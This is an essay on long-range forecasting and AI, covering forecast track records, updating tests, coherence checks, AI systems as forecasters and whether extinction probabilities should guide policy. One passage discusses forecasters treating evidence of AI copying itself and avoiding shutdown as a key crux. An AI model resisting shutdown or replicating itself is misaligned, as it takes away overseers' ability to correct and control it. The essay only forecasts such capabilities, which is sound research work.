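Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts of ten years or more that he could check, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Other forecasts were precise, but reliable data no longer existed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and few studies recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. In many cases, nobody seems to have planned to check the answers.

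Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, avoided several of these problems. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Some concerned which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and others concerned which borders would change. These are the average results for people who specialised in each subject and people who did not:

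| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear powers: discrimination (higher is better) | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Borders: Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: discrimination | 0.033 | 0.038 |

Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders. Their advantage came mainly from being better at telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. On both subjects, they beat a forecast that always gave the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. As forecasts reached further into the future, errors grew about 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons.

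Some people can therefore forecast some things 25 years ahead. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. AI capabilities have changed fast, so the study is better evidence that long-range forecasting skill is possible than that anyone can forecast AI that far ahead.

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance within 25 years and the others gave 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Over 100 years, however, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group is more skilled doesn't help settle the longer question. A forecaster who gives a disaster a very low probability will also look good until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues warn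 that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

### Looking for early signs

Two people who disagree about the distant future can look for a question that will be settled sooner and whose answer would change their minds. Forecasters call such a question a crux. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project to find cruxes about AI risk. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

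The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why the estimates moved so little. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Little of even this small movement came from persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

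One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would be reassured if years passed without one. For the median pair of participants, the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%.

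Most of the other candidate questions had less effect. The highest-ranked questions for the worried group were about AI safety research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Answers to questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability would do little to change either group's view of catastrophe. A run of surprising benchmark results should therefore change forecasts of the next benchmark much more than either group's forecast of catastrophe.

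Strong cruxes are rare because someone with coherent beliefs can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Her probability today is already the average of the ones she might hold later. Two people can therefore expect a finding to bring them closer on average only if they also disagree about how likely that finding is.

Suppose a worried forecaster thinks a certain finding has a 60% chance of emerging. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it did and 17.5% if it didn't, so her current estimate is 25%. A sceptic gives the finding a 20% chance and would put the risk at 4% with it and 0.25% without it, so his current estimate is 1%. The gap between them is 24 points now, and would be 26 points with the finding and about 17 without it. An onlooker who gives the finding a 40% chance therefore expects the answer to narrow the gap by about three points, to about 21. The real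 participants had too few disagreements of this kind about the years before 2030.

Their disagreements were about the more distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the others. But the sceptics' median estimate for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the others' was 2045. The results available in 2030 can do little to show which estimate is closer.

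### The Olympiad forecasts

The best-known attempt to use an early sign to settle a wider dispute involved Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through several years of visibly accelerating growth. Yudkowsky thought the decisive change could come much more abruptly. They looked for a nearer event they disagreed about and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Early in 2022, Christiano recorded their probabilities that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by 2025. His was below 8%, and Yudkowsky's was above 16%.

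AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This is moderate evidence for Yudkowsky, who had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had been undecided about which of them better understood AI's progress in mathematics should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, which is almost no evidence.

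The likelihood ratio is smaller for the larger dispute over whether AI progress is abrupt or gradual, because the two men's numbers also reflected their opinions about mathematics contests. Suppose a reader thinks that gold by 2025 had a 14% chance if AI progress tends to be abrupt and a 10% chance if it tends to be gradual. The ratio is then 1.4, which raises her probability of abrupt progress from 50% to 58%. The 2024 result also matters, because Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of gold that year, which looks more like steady progress than a leap. The medal is no evidence about whether people would keep control of far more capable systems, which is the part of Yudkowsky's view that most people care about.

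### Testing how a forecast changes

A calibrated forecaster's revisions should not be predictable in direction. If she expects to say 50% next month, she should say 50% now. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test on this principle that requires no opinion about what any piece of news was worth. For a yes-or-no question on which a rational forecaster starts at probability p,

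expected total of squared changes before the answer is known = p(1 − p)

If her probability is p now and p′ after her next revision, the average of p′ is p, so the average of (p′ − p)² equals the average of p′² minus p². When these are added up over all her revisions, the middle terms cancel, leaving the average square of her final probability minus p², where p is her starting probability. Her final probability is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its average is p. The sum of her squared revisions therefore averages p − p².

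If a forecast starts at 30%, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average by the time the answer is known. If the answer arrives all at once, the forecast drops by 0.3 with 70% probability or rises by 0.7 with 30% probability, so the average squared change is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the news arrives gradually, each change is smaller, but the squares still add up to 0.21 on average.

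Now suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, up to 60% and back to 30% again. Each change adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.36. She is back where she started, so she should expect another 0.21 before the question is settled. She has changed her mind a good deal without becoming more certain, which suggests that she overreacts to news.

One such record doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, because a rational forecaster sometimes meets a run of contradictory evidence. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Too little movement in a single record can never show that a forecaster is irrational. The test works better on many forecasts together. Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical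 events, movement was 20% greater than rational forecasting would produce, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will adjust their probabilities too much after a typical week's announcements and too little after a rare result that provides strong evidence.

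For several reasons, the test does not carry over to published AGI dates, even though these have moved back and forth much like the forecaster who swings between 30% and 60%. Many people who publish such dates moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to December 2030 before he partly reversed the change.

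A date has no fixed scale, unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster whose range of possible values was wide enough. Testing date forecasts therefore requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was each time, but many forecasters publish only a median, which doesn't obey the same rule as an average.

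Forecast dates can also drift in a predictable direction for good reasons. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. Her median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. Her forecasts are consistent even though these revisions are predictable, because the likely small delay each year is balanced by a small chance that AGI arrives and the wait drops to zero.

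People who revise their AGI dates in the same month have usually read the same news, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. Probabilities for a fixed date would be a better test of whether forecasters update well. Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2030 went from 55% to 40% and then to 50%. Her total movement, the sum of her squared changes, is 0.0325. Augenblick and Rabin advise against relying on their main statistical test when the total movement in the data is below 3, and reaching 3 would take about 90 records like hers. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 are therefore not good evidence that anyone was updating badly.

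### Checking that probabilities fit together

A reader can find some errors without waiting for any outcome, because related probabilities constrain one another. If the chance of an event in one period is f, and it stays the same in each of T independent periods, then

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − f)^T

At 1% a year, this gives 63.4% over a century. Someone who adds the yearly risks would say 100%, and someone who averages them would say 1%. The nuclear-war forecasts of 1997 are a useful test. The table compares each group's average answers with what its 10-year figure implies if the risk stayed constant:

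| Within | Specialists said | Implied | Others said | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' answers closely fit a constant risk, while the others raised theirs far too slowly to fit one. That could be reasonable if they expected the danger to fade, and averaging people with very different views also flattens the curve somewhat. But the gap is large enough that a reader should ask for an explanation. The specialists also came closest to a constant risk on the questions about new nuclear powers, where they were the most accurate. Tetlock and colleagues point out that an incoherent forecaster can still get lucky. If someone's first estimate is too high and they barely raise it for longer periods, the two mistakes partly cancel out.

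Conditional forecasts allow another check. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried participant with an overall estimate of 25%. A crux has a 20% chance of turning out "yes", after which she would say 6.2%. Otherwise she would say 29.7%. These fit, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If she had said 40% instead of 29.7%, her answers would imply an overall risk of 33%, and she would have to change at least one of her four numbers.

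Such checks can also show where forecasters disagree. The sceptics' median forecasts were 0.12% for the catastrophe and 90% for very capable AI, while the worried group's were 20% and 88%. If only very capable AI could cause the catastrophe, these forecasts imply that the risk once such AI exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. These figures are rough because they combine medians, but they show that the groups disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do, since they give almost the same probability that it will arrive.

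However, both groups could pass all of these coherence checks, and at least one of them would still be badly wrong.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer thousands of questions, so their records grow much faster than a person's. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with a group of superforecasters. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. In July the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched the group, meaning their scores were statistically indistinguishable from skilled people's. That news comes from Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. He also reports that Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and that AI systems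 held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer contest. He compares these results to exhibition matches.

Superforecasters themselves had doubted in advance that such a result would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects their reasons:

- The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024. AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.
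- Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where fast access to data counts for more than judgment.
- New AI systems take the test every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, as Preseen does on the other side. Good Judgment's objections are still sound, and direct contests have been less favourable to AI. When Metaculus gave the same new questions to a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, the human team scored higher in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In May 2026 they still led the individual systems on its leaderboard. The fairest reading is that AI systems are close to the best people on short-range questions with plenty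 of data, but that nobody has shown they are better.

Many hard-to-test questions are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments restrict AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Specialists at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still behind top superforecasters. They are also testing AI on Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how often each outcome follows, which is impossible with real policies.

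AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as people do. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. One 5% event proves little, and some specialists regard the errors since 2022 as a single large miss that affected many related questions. Others suspect that starting from base rates, which works well elsewhere, works badly for AI. The specialists said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would lead to. An AI forecaster's excellent record on elections or sport is therefore weak support for the date it gives for AGI.

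### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability can't provide that justification unless it has a basis.

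Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones strike and how size relates to frequency, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times smaller than that.

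Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't identify the better forecaster of rare events. In their example, one forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better using the log score, and about a trillion using the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias.

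This conclusion is too strong. The calculation has the two people forecast different events, so luck affects each score separately. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Larger errors are even easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore identify people who habitually overestimate how likely such events are. It could not show that forecasters' skill carries over to AI, which is the objection's strongest point.

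One reply is that the same uncertainty applies to arguments against restricting AI. In the discussion of the essay on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, but asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That is also a claim about how probable extinction is under different policies, and it has no better reference class. They favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether such policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. This is a political principle, and people who think waiting is more dangerous may reject it.

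Another reader pointed out that the chance of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, so a low estimate may assume precautions that someone then uses the estimate to argue against. Better forecasting wouldn't solve this problem. A forecast meant for policy should therefore state which policies it assumes.

Governments may also be able to choose a policy without knowing the exact probability. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. On that view, a government needs to know only whether the risk exceeds some threshold. But the sceptics' median of 0.12% and the worried group's 20% might still fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and no current method can determine which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that these numbers shouldn't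 go into a cost-benefit calculation as if they were accident rates, but that doesn't mean governments should act as if the risk were zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection hardly applies to most AI milestones. They consider forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects achievable and useful, and they think a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill on others. For these forecasts, they warn about how milestones are defined. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

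### A checklist applied to one claim

Astral Codex Ten confidently predicts that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude will match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026, a forecast nobody can score yet. It argues that specialised AI forecasters already equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised ones.

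| What to ask | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| What would settle it? | The date is clear, but the claim specifies no test. ForecastBench and a live contest against people could give different answers. |
| How sure is the forecaster? | There is no probability, although "will" suggests at least 90%. |
| How have similar forecasts done? | In February the median superforecaster expected AI to win on ForecastBench by 2028. AI had probably drawn level by July, so that date now looks too late. |
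| What do early signs imply? | A six-month lag behind the July result points to January 2027, or somewhat earlier if specialised systems had drawn level before the announcement. |
| How has the forecast changed? | A single statement leaves no revisions to examine. |
| Does it fit related claims? | Yes. It covers only ordinary questions, so weakness on conditional ones doesn't contradict it. |

The claim may well come true, but the evidence doesn't support 90%. The July result and the six-month lag put the date within weeks of the deadline, and an error of two months in either could move it to the other side. A probability nearer 50% would be easier to defend, but only after someone has chosen the test.
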